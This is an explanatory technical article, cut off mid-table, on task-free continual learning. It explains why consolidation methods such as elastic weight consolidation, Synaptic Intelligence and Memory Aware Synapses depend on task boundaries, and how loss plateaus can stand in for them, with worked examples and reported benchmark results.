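# Task-free continual learning: consolidation without task boundaries, compared with task-aware methods

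## What is a task boundary, and what does it tell a learner?

Continual learning is the branch of machine learning that deals with training one model on data that changes over time, so that the model gains new abilities without losing old ones. Engineers usually train a neural network by making many passes over a shuffled dataset, then freeze its weights. When new data arrives, they tend to retrain the whole network from scratch on both old and new data, because training on the new data alone damages its existing abilities. The expense of this retraining is a large part of the practical case for continual learning, according to *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024).

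A learner's stream is the ordered sequence of data it receives. Researchers usually divide the stream into tasks, which are stretches they treat as separate learning problems, such as photographs of animals followed by photographs of vehicles. A task boundary is the moment in training when one task gives way to another. Many methods for protecting old knowledge act at that moment. These methods are task-aware, meaning they must be given the boundaries, a task label for each example, or both during training. Task-free methods receive neither. In *Task-Free Continual Learning*, Aljundi, Kelchtermans and Tuytelaars (2018) argued for task-free methods on the grounds that practical applications rarely come with marked tasks and that the data may change suddenly or gradually at any time without notice.

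### Why new training erases old abilities

A network learns by gradient descent. Each step computes the gradient of the loss on a small batch of examples (the direction in which the error on those examples grows fastest) and moves the weights a short way in the opposite direction. The step uses only the examples in that batch, but it can also change the loss on earlier data. Let g be the gradient on the current batch, h the gradient on some earlier data and η the step size. The loss on the earlier data changes by roughly −η(g · h), so it falls when the two gradients point broadly the same way (g · h > 0) and rises when they point in broadly opposite directions (g · h < 0). *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning* (Lopez-Paz and Ranzato, 2017) uses the sign of this product to protect earlier learning. Ordinary training works without such protection because shuffling keeps bringing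 back examples of every kind, so later steps can correct increases in their loss. On a changing stream, the old examples no longer appear, and these increases go uncorrected.

Catastrophic forgetting is a sharp loss of earlier abilities when a network trains on new data. Early researchers expected the loss to be mild. In 1986, Hinton and colleagues guessed that the many small weight changes would mostly cancel out in their effect on earlier tasks. In 1989, McCloskey and Cohen taught a small network the seventeen single-digit sums that involve a one, and then the seventeen that involve a two. After a single round of training on the twos, the network could no longer answer the ones properly. McCloskey and Cohen called the effect catastrophic because people forget far less severely.

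Language models also forget old tasks when they are trained on new ones. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer of two million parameters on four tasks in turn: adding three-digit numbers, reversing digits, sorting digits and adding modulo 1000. As the model learned each new task, its accuracy on the previous ones collapsed. When the researchers mixed in examples of the old tasks that the model itself had generated, the forgetting disappeared. The model could evidently retain all four tasks, so a lack of capacity cannot explain the collapse.

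A collapsed score also does not prove that the knowledge is gone. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) describes transformers that learned an artificial grammar and were then trained on text from a version with some rules deleted. Their behaviour changed early, while the internal representations behind the old behaviour deteriorated only after much longer training.

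Most remedies add a second term to the loss so that the gradient again reflects earlier learning. A weight penalty, of which elastic weight consolidation is the best-known example, discourages changes to weights that mattered earlier. It adds (λ/2) Σᵢ Ωᵢ(θᵢ − aᵢ)², where θᵢ is a weight, the anchor aᵢ is the earlier value towards which the penalty pulls it, the importance Ωᵢ is an estimate of how much earlier performance depends on it, and λ sets the overall strength. Distillation trains the network to reproduce the outputs that an earlier copy of itself gives on a chosen set of inputs. Replay puts stored or generated examples from earlier in the stream back into training.

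The same pull can hinder new learning, because a weight with a large Ωᵢ resists every change, including changes that the new task needs. This is the stability–plasticity trade-off, where plasticity is a network's capacity to learn new data. Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues (2018), in *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning*, call the resulting difficulty in learning intransigence, and expect a heavier penalty to reduce forgetting but increase intransigence. The extreme case is catastrophic remembering, in which the network holds on to old knowledge so rigidly that it cannot learn new data. Bonnet, Cottart and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian continual learning and forgetting in neural networks*, treat this as the opposite extreme to catastrophic forgetting.

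The amount of plasticity lost to a given amount of protection varies a good deal. Marek and colleagues took small language models that had learned English and Spanish and trained them further on Spanish, with a penalty on changes in their outputs. A model that had seen only 20 tokens of text per parameter improved its Spanish without losing English. A model that had seen 17,000 tokens per parameter was near capacity, and could improve in one language only by getting worse in the other. Plasticity can also decay for reasons unrelated to protection, so a network that has stopped learning isn't necessarily over-protected. Meinert, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem*, point out that changes left over from earlier learning can by themselves make a network progressively harder to train.

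### Three separate pieces of information

The anchor, the importance estimates and the earlier copy of the network all describe the network at some particular time, and somebody or something has to choose that time. The end of a task is the obvious choice, since training has settled and the new task has not yet done any harm. Aljundi and colleagues describe boundaries as indicating good moments to consolidate, that is, to make existing knowledge harder for later training to overwrite. But "knowing the tasks" can mean any of three things:

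- when the task changes during training (the task boundary);
- which task each training example belongs to (task identity in training);
- which task each test example belongs to (task identity at test time).

A learner given task labels during training can also detect the boundaries, because the label changes when the task does. A boundary signal alone doesn't show whether the new data comes from a new task or an earlier one. Meinert and colleagues also distinguish how the two are used. A learner can use a boundary to decide when to consolidate or reorganise experience, and a task identity to choose its behaviour. Whether the learner receives task identity at test time is independent of whether it had either signal in training. Learners are commonly trained with every boundary marked and then tested without task labels.

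### One digit, three scenarios

A surprising amount of the difficulty comes from the test conditions. *Three types of incremental learning* (van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias, 2022) distinguishes three scenarios by what the network receives and must answer at test time. Its running example is Split MNIST, which divides a standard collection of handwritten digits into five tasks of two digits each. A network might train on 0 and 1, then 2 and 3, and so on through 8 and 9, and then be tested on an image of a 4.

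In task-incremental learning, the network receives the image and its task identity, so it only has to choose between 4 and 5. In domain-incremental learning, it receives only the image and decides whether the digit is even or odd. This decision is the same in every task, so the network doesn't need to work out which task the image came from. In class-incremental learning, it also receives only the image, but it must choose among all ten digits. It therefore has to distinguish a 4 from a 1 or a 9, although no task included a 4 with either of those digits.

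The table gives the final accuracies, in per cent, that van de Ven and colleagues measured on Split MNIST. X stands for the inputs, C for the tasks and Y for the possible answers within a task. The replay method here stores 100 examples of each digit.

| Scenario | Function to learn | Plain training in sequence | Elastic weight consolidation | Replay | All data at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
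| Task-incremental | X × C → Y | 84.3 | 99.1 | 99.0 | 99.7 |
| Domain-incremental | X → Y | 60.1 | 63.0 | 93.8 | 98.6 |
| Class-incremental | X → C × Y | 19.9 | 20.6 | 88.8 | 98.2 |

Task identity was available during training in all of these runs, so the fall from 99 to 21 per cent for the same weight penalty comes from the test conditions and the question asked, not from missing boundaries. A network that recognises only the last two of the ten digits it learned would score about 20 per cent. The researchers hypothesise that a penalty can preserve the network's ability to tell 0 from 1 while it learns to tell 2 from 3, but that, unlike replay, it doesn't let the network compare 1 with 2.

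The 99 per cent in the first row is less impressive than it looks, because five small separate networks, one for each task and no larger in total, reached 99.6 per cent with no possibility of forgetting. A comparison between task-free and task-aware methods must use the same scenario for both, or the difference between scenarios will outweigh the effect of the boundaries.

A learner that isn't officially given task identity may also be able to infer it from the labels. In class-incremental learning on Split MNIST, each task has its own digits, so a training batch that contains only 2s and 3s identifies its own task. Zeno, Golan and colleagues (2018) used this in *Task Agnostic Continual Learning Using Online Variational Bayes* by training only the output units for the digits present in the batch. This raised the accuracy of plain gradient descent from 19 to 53 per cent, using no more data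 than earlier experiments had.

### Streams that have no boundary

In Split MNIST, each task ends at a definite step, whether or not the learner is told. Zeno and colleagues describe two cases without such a step, one in which tasks mix during a slow transition and one in which the data itself drifts.

Van de Ven and colleagues give a formula for streams that mix tasks. Let Dₜ be the data distribution of task t, and let πₜ(n) be the probability that the nth example comes from that task. The stream at step n then follows the mixture Σₜ πₜ(n)Dₜ. At a sharp boundary, π for the old task drops from one to zero in a single step. In a slow transition it falls over thousands of steps, so batches hold mostly 0s and 1s at first, then an even mix of both tasks, then mostly 2s and 3s. The tasks still exist, but no single step separates them. If an anchor is taken late in the transition, the network has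 already lost some of what it learned about the old digits, and if it is taken early, the anchor misses whatever the network would still have learned about them.

Drift removes the tasks as well as the boundaries. Zeno and colleagues give the example of images of cheetahs that slowly change into cats. Another example would be digits that rotate through a continuous range of angles. The sum over tasks then becomes an integral over a continuous quantity. As of 2024, van de Ven and colleagues knew of no systematic study of this case. Most task-free experiments instead mix discrete tasks, including Zeno and colleagues' own test with gradual change and the blurred stream in *Is Prompt Selection Necessary for Task-Free Online Continual Learning?* (2026). The evidence that methods work without boundaries therefore comes mostly from discrete tasks with gradual transitions.

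A clear boundary in the dataset need not be a large change for the network. The detector in *Unifying Detection and Adaptation in Task-Free Continual Learning* (2026) often kept using its existing parameters when a stream of language tasks moved to a related task, but it responded to variation within a single dataset.

"Task-free" here describes what a method receives in training, so a task-free method can run on a stream with sharp boundaries as long as they are unannounced. *LargeMonitor* (2026) sets a stricter condition, with no task identities in training or testing. "Task-agnostic" has two incompatible uses. Zeno and colleagues apply it to learning without knowledge of the boundaries in training. *Relative Parameter Importance in Task-Agnostic Replay-Free Continual Learning* (Suresh, Nkisi-Orji and Wiratunga, 2026) applies it to a method that needs no task identity at test time but still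 trains task by task. For each new task, the method trains a temporary copy of the network on that task alone, uses the copy to identify the weights that matter more to the past than to the present, and only then trains the main network under a penalty. It needs boundaries to determine when to make the copy, so it is task-aware despite the title. The quickest way to check a paper that uses "task-agnostic" is to look for a step that the algorithm runs once per task.

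### Measuring what a learner keeps

Lopez-Paz and Ranzato score a continual learner by testing it on every task after it finishes each one. They record the results in a grid, where R(i, j) is the accuracy on task j after training on task i. The invented numbers below compare two learners, A with weak protection and B with strong protection.

| Learner and moment of testing | Task 1 | Task 2 |
|---|---|---|
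| A, after training on task 1 | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| A, after training on task 2 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| B, after training on task 1 | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| B, after training on task 2 | 0.93 | 0.67 |

Average accuracy is the mean over all tasks at the end of training. It is (0.70 + 0.90)/2 = 0.80 for A and (0.93 + 0.67)/2 = 0.80 for B, although the two learners fail in opposite ways.

Backward transfer is the final accuracy on an earlier task minus the accuracy just after learning it, averaged over all tasks but the last. A scores 0.70 − 0.95 = −0.25 and B scores 0.93 − 0.95 = −0.02. Chaudhry and colleagues define forgetting as the best accuracy the learner ever had on an earlier task minus its accuracy now, averaged in the same way, which gives 0.25 for A and 0.02 for B. B's weakness is its higher intransigence, which is how far a learner's accuracy on a new task falls below that of a reference model trained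 on all the data together. If that reference scores 0.93 on task 2, A falls short by 0.03 and B by 0.26.

With two tasks, forgetting is backward transfer with the sign reversed, but over longer sequences the two measures can differ. Chaudhry and colleagues give the example of a first task whose accuracy is 0.7, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5 after each of four tasks is learned. Backward transfer for that task is its final accuracy minus its initial accuracy, or −0.2. Forgetting is its peak accuracy minus its final accuracy, or 0.3, which includes the loss of the 0.1 gained from learning the second task.

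Results from Lopez-Paz and Ranzato show why one number is not enough. They trained a plain network on twenty tasks of rotated digits in sequence. With one pass over each task, final average accuracy was 0.53 and backward transfer was −0.08. With five passes, final average accuracy fell to 0.43 and backward transfer to −0.40. These figures imply that average accuracy just after learning each task rose from about 0.61 to about 0.81, even though final average accuracy fell.

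A grid with one row per task also misses changes in accuracy between the rows. Accuracy on old tasks can drop sharply during a transition and later recover, an effect known as the stability gap, which only more frequent testing detects. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato allow for more frequent testing by letting the grid have as many rows as there are training examples. The columns are harder to do without. *Implicit Assumptions About Tasks in Continual Learning* (Korte, Bedhotiya and colleagues, 2026) points out that forgetting and transfer are defined over segments of the stream, so an experimenter who reports them must draw boundaries for the evaluation even when the learner trains without any.

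## Why does elastic weight consolidation need boundaries?

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) replaces the data of an old task with a quadratic approximation to that task's loss. The approximation is good only near the weights where the learner computes it, and only if training on the old task has settled there. The learner also needs the old task's data to measure how steeply the loss rises in each direction. It has both the settled weights and the data at the end of a task, but no longer has them once the next task is under way.

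### From Bayes' rule to a penalty

Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, derived EWC by treating the weights θ as uncertain. A prior distribution p(θ) says how plausible each setting of the weights is before any data arrives. Bayes' rule combines it with the data to give a posterior distribution. If A and B stand for the data of two tasks, the posterior after both is

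log p(θ | A, B) = log p(B | θ) + log p(θ | A) − log p(B | A).

The first term on the right is the loss on task B with its sign reversed. The last term doesn't depend on θ, so it has no effect on which weights are best. The middle term contains all the information from task A, where the posterior from A serves as the prior for B. With the exact posterior, the learner would no longer need A's data.

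No one can compute that posterior exactly for a large network, so EWC approximates it with a Gaussian. Huszár (2017), in *On Quadratic Penalties in Elastic Weight Consolidation*, sets out the steps:

1. Train on task A until the weights reach a minimum of −log p(θ | A). These weights become the anchor, a.
2. Expand that function around a as a constant, a linear term given by its slope and a quadratic term given by its curvature. At a minimum the slope is zero, so the linear term vanishes.
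3. Replace the curvature with the number of examples in A times the Fisher information matrix, which requires only first derivatives and never yields a negative curvature.
4. Keep only the diagonal of the matrix, which has one entry Fᵢ for each weight. The full matrix for a network of a million weights would have a trillion entries.

The learner then trains on task B by minimising

loss on B + (λ/2) Σᵢ Fᵢ(θᵢ − aᵢ)².

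This is the general weight penalty with the Fisher information as the importance. The strength λ replaces the number of examples, and experimenters tune it by trial. The diagonal entry for weight i is

Fᵢ = E over inputs x, E over answers y drawn from p(y | x), of (∂ log p(y | x)/∂θᵢ)².

For each input from the old task, the learner computes how fast the log-probability of each possible answer changes with weight i. It squares these rates and averages them over the inputs and answers, counting each answer in proportion to the probability the network gives it. Without the squaring, the individual gradients would cancel at a minimum.

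Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested whether these importances help by training a network on several versions of the handwritten digits, each with its pixels scrambled in a different fixed order. With an equal penalty on every weight, the network retained much of what it had learned on the first task but couldn't learn the second properly. Weighting the penalty by the Fisher importances let it learn the second task while retaining the first.

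After a further test, the researchers concluded that EWC is overconfident about which weights are unimportant. They trained a network to play the Atari game Breakout and then added noise to its weights. Noise concentrated on weights with low Fisher values hurt the score less than noise spread evenly, so the Fisher does help identify weights that matter. But noise confined to directions that should have had no effect according to the Fisher did as much damage as the noise concentrated on low-Fisher weights.

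### One weight and two tasks

The role of the boundary is easy to see in a network whose output is its single weight, θ. In task A, the network predicts noisy readings with mean 0 and variance ¼, so its average loss, ignoring a constant, is 2θ². In task B, the readings have mean 1 and variance 1, so the average loss is ½(θ − 1)².

The gradient of A's loss for a single reading y is −4(y − θ). At θ = 0, the gradient averages zero and its square averages 16 × ¼ = 4. The second average is the Fisher information, which equals the curvature of 2θ². The table gives the weight after training on B with λ = 1.

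| Training on task B | Final θ | Loss on A | Loss on B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Anchor 0, importance 4 | 0.2 | 0.08 | 0.32 |
| Anchor 0.6, importance 4 | 0.68 | 0.92 | 0.05 |
| Anchor 0.6, importance 1 | 0.8 | 1.28 | 0.02 |

With the anchor at 0, EWC minimises ½(θ − 1)² + 2θ². Its slope, (θ − 1) + 4θ, is zero at θ = 0.2. The penalty equals A's loss, so 0.2 also minimises the two tasks' combined loss. The match is exact only because A's loss is quadratic. A real network's loss has a more complicated shape, and the penalty approximates it less reliably as the weights move away from the anchor.

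In the third row, the learner copies its weight too late, after training on B has moved it to 0.6. The slope is then (θ − 1) + 4(θ − 0.6), and the weight settles at 0.68. The loss on A is more than eleven times what it was with the anchor at 0. The importance is still correct, so the anchor's position causes all of this damage.

The damage can be traced to the second step of the derivation. Expanded around 0.6, A's true loss is

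0.72 + 2.4(θ − 0.6) + 2(θ − 0.6)².

EWC keeps only the last term. At θ = 0 the linear term was zero, so leaving it out made no difference. At θ = 0.6 its coefficient is 2.4, and leaving it out removes the pull back towards 0. A learner could in principle store the slope as well as the curvature, but measuring the slope would require readings from task A, which the stream no longer supplies.

The importance also depends on A's data. If the learner measures the importance at 0.6 using the readings arriving then, it gets the curvature of task B, which is 1. The fourth row shows the result of both errors together.

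### What the learner computes at the end of a task

When a task ends, an EWC learner copies its current weights as the anchor. It then goes through the task's data again with the weights fixed and averages the squared gradients to estimate each weight's importance. Once it has stored these results, it can discard the data. Kirkpatrick and colleagues count three numbers for each weight: its current value, its anchor and its importance.

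In the original form of EWC, each finished task can have its own penalty. *Three scenarios for continual learning* (2019) describes this version, in which each task's Fisher information is evaluated at the weights the network had when it finished that task. It also notes that the original paper did not specify how to calculate the Fisher values. Programmers have calculated them in different ways, and *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning* (van de Ven, 2025) compares five of these. Van de Ven trained networks on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, divided into five tasks of two classes each. The networks received the task identity at test time.

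| How the Fisher information is computed | Final accuracy (%) | Training time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Every possible label, all training examples | 84.91 | 972 |
| Every possible label, 500 random examples | 84.57 | 668 |
| One label per example, drawn from the network's predictions | 83.77 | 817 |
| The correct label only ("empirical Fisher") | 83.28 | 817 |
| The correct label only, gradients combined in batches of 128 before squaring | 83.38 | 667 |
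| No penalty | 69.53 | 627 |

Every version of the penalty raised accuracy by at least 13 percentage points, and the exact calculation added about one and a half more. On the easier Split MNIST, the best accuracies hardly differed, but the best value of λ differed by orders of magnitude between the batched and exact versions. This may be because averaging gradients before squaring them cancels most of their noise. In the one-weight example, averaging 128 independent gradients this way reduces the importance from 4 to about 4/128, so λ has to be 128 times larger to give the same pull. Van de Ven therefore advises researchers not to copy a value of λ from another paper, and to say how they computed the Fisher information. He suspects that the batched version is the most common, because popular continual learning libraries use it.

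In the second row of the table, a random sample of 500 examples gave nearly the same accuracy as the full dataset, so consolidation doesn't require the learner to store an entire task. But the sample has to represent the task. Aljundi and colleagues warn in *Task-Free Continual Learning* that the last few consecutive examples from a stream can give misleading importances, because they may not reflect what the network has learned. A learner can draw a representative sample much more easily if it knows where the task began and ended.

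### Online EWC: one anchor and a fading sum

Keeping a separate penalty for each task makes storage grow with the number of tasks, and Huszár showed that it also counts early tasks twice. In the one-weight example, the weight is at 0.2 after both tasks, and the two losses add up to 2.5(θ − 0.2)² plus a constant. A single penalty with its anchor at 0.2 and importance 4 + 1 = 5 therefore represents both tasks exactly. Separate penalties, with importance 4 around 0 and importance 1 around 0.2, have their combined minimum at 0.04, which is too close to A's optimum because the anchor at 0.2 already accounts for A.

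Schwarz, Luketina and colleagues (2018), in *Progress & Compress*, built online EWC on this correction. At the end of task k, the learner moves its only anchor to the current weights and updates a running importance:

Sₖ = γSₖ₋₁ + Fₖ.

While the network learns the next task, the penalty uses γSₖ. The factor γ is slightly below 1, so the importance of old tasks fades and makes room for new ones. The method also rescales each task's Fisher values before adding them, because otherwise tasks on which the network makes very confident predictions would tend to receive more protection than others.

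One test of online EWC used Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters from 50 alphabets, and treated each alphabet as a task. After one pass through all 50, online EWC had an average accuracy of 70.0 per cent, the original EWC 67.3 per cent and plain training 26.2 per cent. The gap between the two forms of EWC is smaller than the variation between different task orders, but online EWC needed 446,000 parameters in total and the original 11.1 million. Moving the anchor is a disadvantage when training stops before the network has properly settled. With a deliberately small network trained on scrambled digits, the original EWC kept higher accuracy on the first task.

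Online EWC uses task boundaries but doesn't need task identities, because it treats every finished task alike. Schwarz and colleagues point out that boundaries are much easier to detect than identities, because a change in simple statistics of the data is often enough to reveal one. They still assume that the learner knows when the data changes.

Kirkpatrick and colleagues had already dropped that assumption in one experiment. Their agent alternated between ten Atari games and inferred the current game from the pixels. It computed the Fisher information at each switch and protected a game only after at least 20 million frames of practice. Telling the agent which game it was playing improved its score only modestly. EWC can evidently run on inferred boundaries, at least when the tasks look as different as two Atari games and the switches are abrupt.

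In online EWC, task boundaries also determine how quickly the importance from earlier tasks fades. Schwarz and colleagues used γ = 0.95 on Omniglot. By the time the network learns the fiftieth alphabet, the first one's contribution to the importance has shrunk to 0.95⁴⁹, or about 8 per cent. If the same update were applied at every training step, that contribution would fall below 1 per cent within a hundred steps. Keeping half of it for 10,000 steps would require a γ of about 0.99993. Without boundaries, the rate of fading therefore has to be set in training steps, even though the number of steps in each task is unknown.

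### Synaptic Intelligence: importance from every step

Synaptic Intelligence looks like a way round the problem, because it gathers importance during ordinary training and needs no separate pass over the data. Zenke, Poole and Ganguli (2017), in *Continual Learning Through Synaptic Intelligence*, start from the fact that a small step changes the loss by roughly Σᵢ gᵢδᵢ, where gᵢ is the gradient for weight i and δᵢ is the distance the weight moves. Each weight keeps its own running total,

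ωᵢ = −Σ gᵢδᵢ, summed over the steps of the task.

With infinitely small steps this sum becomes a path integral along the route that the weights take. Added up over all the weights, it gives the total fall in the loss, so ωᵢ is the part of the improvement due to weight i. When the task ends, the learner converts the total into an importance,

Ωᵢ ← Ωᵢ + ωᵢ/(Δᵢ² + ξ),

where Δᵢ is the distance between the weight's values at the start and end of the task and ξ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The penalty is c Σᵢ Ωᵢ(θᵢ − aᵢ)², with strength c and without the factor of one half.

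Dividing by Δᵢ² gives a quadratic that has its minimum at the final weight and rises by ωᵢ if the weight returns to its starting point. If the single weight in the example starts at −1 and learns task A, the loss falls from 2 to 0 while the weight moves a distance of 1, so the importance is 2/1² = 2. With c = 1, the penalty is 2θ², which again equals A's loss.

This calculation works only over a whole task. If the learner makes the conversion halfway, at θ = −0.5, the loss has fallen by 1.5 and the squared distance is 0.25. The importance is then 6, three times too high, and the penalty pulls the weight back toward −0.5 as it moves on to 0. If the learner makes the conversion late, after task B has moved the weight to 0.6, the running total also includes the 0.42 by which B's loss has fallen, and the learner can't separate this from the fall in A's loss. The importance is then 2.42/1.6²,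 or about 0.95, which is less than half the correct value.

Zenke and colleagues therefore update ωᵢ at every step but leave the importance Ωᵢ and the anchor unchanged until the task ends, when they also reset ωᵢ to zero. Aljundi and colleagues give this delay as the reason that Synaptic Intelligence still depends on boundaries. In a later review, *Theories of synaptic memory consolidation and intelligent plasticity for continual learning*, Zenke and Laborieux (2024) agree that the learner has to consolidate between tasks, and call this a critical drawback. *Continual Learning Mechanisms Compose for Long-Horizon Memorization* (2026) still updates the importance and anchor between tasks. It also replaces negative importances with zero so that a new task can't cancel the protection of earlier ones.

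### Memory Aware Synapses: importance without labels

The exact Fisher information requires no correct labels, but the common empirical versions do, and so does Synaptic Intelligence, which works from the training loss. Aljundi, Babiloni and colleagues (2017), in *Memory Aware Synapses*, use the network's output F(x) instead. Their importance measures how far the output moves when a weight changes slightly:

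Ωᵢ = (1/N) Σₖ ‖∂F(xₖ)/∂θᵢ‖, averaged over N inputs xₖ.

For a network with many outputs, this formula requires a separate backward pass for each output. The researchers save time by differentiating the squared length of the output vector, which takes one pass per example. But the derivative of F² is 2F times the derivative of F, so an input whose output is zero contributes nothing. In the one-weight example, the output after task A is exactly zero, so the shortcut would give the weight no protection.

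Because the measure uses no labels, the learner can compute it on any inputs, including those it sees after training. For example, a network in a surveillance camera could protect the weights it needs for the views the camera records and let the others change. The method also avoids a problem the researchers see in Synaptic Intelligence, which underestimates the importance of weights that a pretrained network uses but that barely change during further training.

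This flexibility applies to the importance but not to the anchor. The penalty still pulls towards the weights the network had when it finished the previous task, and the standard method measures importance after training has converged and adds it to the earlier total. Consolidating more often is difficult because adding up frequent measurements produces very large importances and exploding gradients, as Aljundi and colleagues found in their later task-free work. They used a running mean instead, and used plateaus in the loss to decide when to consolidate.

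### The three importances are nearly interchangeable

In *Unifying Regularisation Methods for Continual Learning*, Benzing (2020) found that these three measures have much more in common than their derivations suggest. Synaptic Intelligence multiplies a gradient by a weight change, but in practice both come from the same small batch of examples. If the batch gradient is the true gradient g plus zero-mean noise with variance σ², the average product under simple gradient descent is proportional to g² + σ² instead of g², and σ² is usually the larger term.

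Benzing separated the terms by using a second, independent batch. On a sequence of tasks from the CIFAR photographs, ordinary Synaptic Intelligence reached 74.4 per cent accuracy, a version with only the noise term reached 75.1 per cent, and a version without it reached 72.5 per cent. Synaptic Intelligence therefore succeeds more because of gradient noise than because of the path integral that motivated it. Benzing showed that the noise term and the importance in Memory Aware Synapses both approximate the square root of the Fisher information. On the same tasks, Memory Aware Synapses reached 73.7 per cent and EWC 73.1 per cent.

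Benzing's own variant uses the running average of each weight's squared gradient that Adam, a common optimiser, already keeps. It takes the square root of this average as the weight's importance, and it reached 74.1 per cent. An adequate importance is therefore available at every step with almost no extra computation. It goes out of date, however, because with Adam's usual settings the average covers roughly the last thousand steps and soon describes the new task. All of these methods, including Benzing's, took their anchor from the end of a task.

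### Why the anchor can't simply follow the weights

A learner without boundaries might try to avoid the choice of moment by consolidating all the time, with the anchor reset to the current weights before every gradient step. This removes the protection completely. The gradient of the penalty (λ/2)Ωᵢ(θᵢ − aᵢ)² is

λΩᵢ(θᵢ − aᵢ).

Immediately after a reset, the anchor aᵢ equals the weight θᵢ, so the penalty's gradient is zero and the next step follows only the new task's loss. If the anchor is reset after every step, the penalty's gradient is zero at the start of each one, however large λ is and however good the estimate of importance. The weights then take exactly the same path as in training without a penalty.

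The table shows the one-weight network as it trains on task B, starting from θ = 0 with importance 4, λ = 1 and a step size of 0.1.

| Steps on task B | θ with the anchor fixed at 0 | θ with the anchor reset before each step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| 2 | 0.150 | 0.190 |
| 3 | 0.175 | 0.271 |
| 4 | 0.188 | 0.344 |
| Many | 0.2 | 1 |

The first step is the same in both columns because the penalty has no effect until the weight moves away from its anchor. After that, the fixed anchor pulls the weight back harder as the distance grows, while the reset anchor never pulls it back.

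Resetting the anchor less often restores some of the penalty's force, but it only slows the forgetting of task A. Suppose the learner trains on B until the weight settles, resets the anchor, and continues on B with the importance held at 4. The weight settles at 0.2, then 0.36, then 0.49, covering a fifth of the remaining distance to 1 each time. The penalty opposes movement away from the latest anchor, but each reset moves that anchor further from task A's solution.

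Some methods apply the pull after the gradient step instead of including it in the loss. *Fast Spatial Memory with Elastic Test-Time Training* (Ma, Yu and colleagues, 2026) does this in a model that reconstructs scenes from long sequences of images and updates some of its weights after each chunk of input. The pull moves a weight from its updated value θ′ to θ′ − λF(θ′ − a), where a is the anchor. If the anchor is reset for every chunk to the weight's value before the update, θ, the pull still has an effect, but it only reduces the step size for important weights, because each weight keeps a fraction 1 − λF of its latest change. If λF is 0.5, the one-weight network takes half-length steps and still ends at 1. Ma and colleagues preferred an anchor that follows a running average of past weights.

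The opposite choice is never to move the anchor. *Free-Energy-Gated Plasticity for Real-Time Online Motor Learning in Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) uses a version of Synaptic Intelligence as a comparison method for a robot whose training has no marked boundaries. This version recomputes the importance at every update but keeps the anchor at the initial weights. The penalty then has an effect, but it pulls the network back towards its state before any of this training, so it resists both recent and older learning.

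## Can a learner detect when to consolidate?

A learner without boundary signals can monitor its own training loss. A low, steady loss suggests that the weights have settled enough to serve as the anchor for a penalty. In *Task-Free Continual Learning*, Aljundi and colleagues applied this idea to Memory Aware Synapses, a penalty based on each weight's importance, measured by how much the network's output changes when the weight changes. They added rules for when to measure importance, which data to use and how to combine successive measurements.

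### Consolidating on a plateau

The stream delivers a few consecutive examples at a time. After each delivery, the algorithm goes through four steps:

1. Train for several gradient steps on the new examples and a small buffer of old ones, with the penalty in force. Record the loss from the first of these steps in a sliding window of length five.
2. If the window's mean and variance are both below preset thresholds, treat this as a plateau. Measure every weight's importance on the buffer, copy the current weights as the new anchor and empty the window.
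3. After a plateau, wait for a peak before consolidating again. A peak occurs when the window's mean exceeds the last plateau's mean by more than one standard deviation of that plateau's losses.
4. Update the buffer by keeping whichever new or stored examples have the highest loss.

Suppose the thresholds are 0.3 for the mean and 0.1 for the variance, and the last five losses are 0.2, 0.3, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.2. Their mean is 0.24 and their variance is 0.0024, so the algorithm consolidates. Their standard deviation is about 0.05, so the mean of the latest five losses must rise above 0.29 before the algorithm can consolidate again. If unfamiliar data pushes the losses to 0.8, that counts as a peak, and the algorithm consolidates again when the loss settles.

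The algorithm therefore consolidates before the data changes, so the anchor is already in place when new data arrives, and detecting the peak a little late doesn't harm it. The drawback is that nothing specifically protects what the network learns between the plateau and the next change.

The algorithm uses a buffer of hard examples instead of making a full pass over a task's data, as elastic weight consolidation does. It keeps a running average of the importance measurements, all weighted equally. Aljundi and colleagues also tried giving half the weight to the newest measurement, but accuracy fluctuated more.

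### Spheres, soap operas and robots

In the researchers' first experiment, a network classified synthetic points in four dimensions as inside or outside a sphere. It trained on points from one quadrant, then another. With neither the buffer nor the penalty, its accuracy on the first quadrant ended at 50 per cent, no better than guessing. The full method reached 100 per cent on both quadrants.

A harder test used actors' faces from television series, in order of appearance. The network started with image features learned from general photographs and learned to place faces of the same actor close together. An annotator told it only whether two successive tracks of faces showed the same person. Over six episodes of *The Big Bang Theory*, accuracy without the penalty first rose by 20 per cent, then began to fall after the third episode. With the penalty, accuracy kept rising and ended level with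 one pass over the same data in shuffled order. Repeated passes over shuffled data did only 8 per cent better. On *Breaking Bad*, where lighting and locations vary more, the penalty as much as doubled accuracy.

The method can also work without an annotator, because two faces in the same image must belong to different people. On *The Big Bang Theory*, however, the penalty helped only in the last episode, which had many more such pairs than most other episodes.

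In the robot experiments, a network learned to choose one of three steering directions from a camera image by imitating a controller that used a laser range finder. A simulated drone flew through four corridors with different textures and obstacles, and without the penalty the network tended to forget the early ones. Aljundi and colleagues report that in a longer run of about 10,000 frames through ten corridors, the final accuracy was about 80 per cent with the penalty and 70 per cent without it.

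A real wheeled robot trained in a small arena also reduced its collisions faster with the penalty. The arena never changed, so the penalty helped even though there was no task boundary to detect. But the robot's own movements made the data uneven, since a run of collisions on one side would teach it to turn the other way too often.

### How much of the gain comes from the buffer?

In the television tests, the comparison network without the penalty also had the buffer, so the gains above come from the penalty. Removing the buffer lowered accuracy both with and without the penalty. The buffer also supports the penalty, because the algorithm measures importance on the buffer's contents.

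*Online-LoRA* (Wei, Li and Marculescu, 2025) gives numbers for this interaction. It applies the same kind of plateau and peak detection to a pretrained vision transformer. At each plateau, the method updates the importances and adds a new adapter, a small set of trainable weights. It stores only four hard examples. The table shows final accuracy, in per cent, on a collection of sketches divided into 10 or 20 tasks.

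| Components | 10 tasks | 20 tasks |
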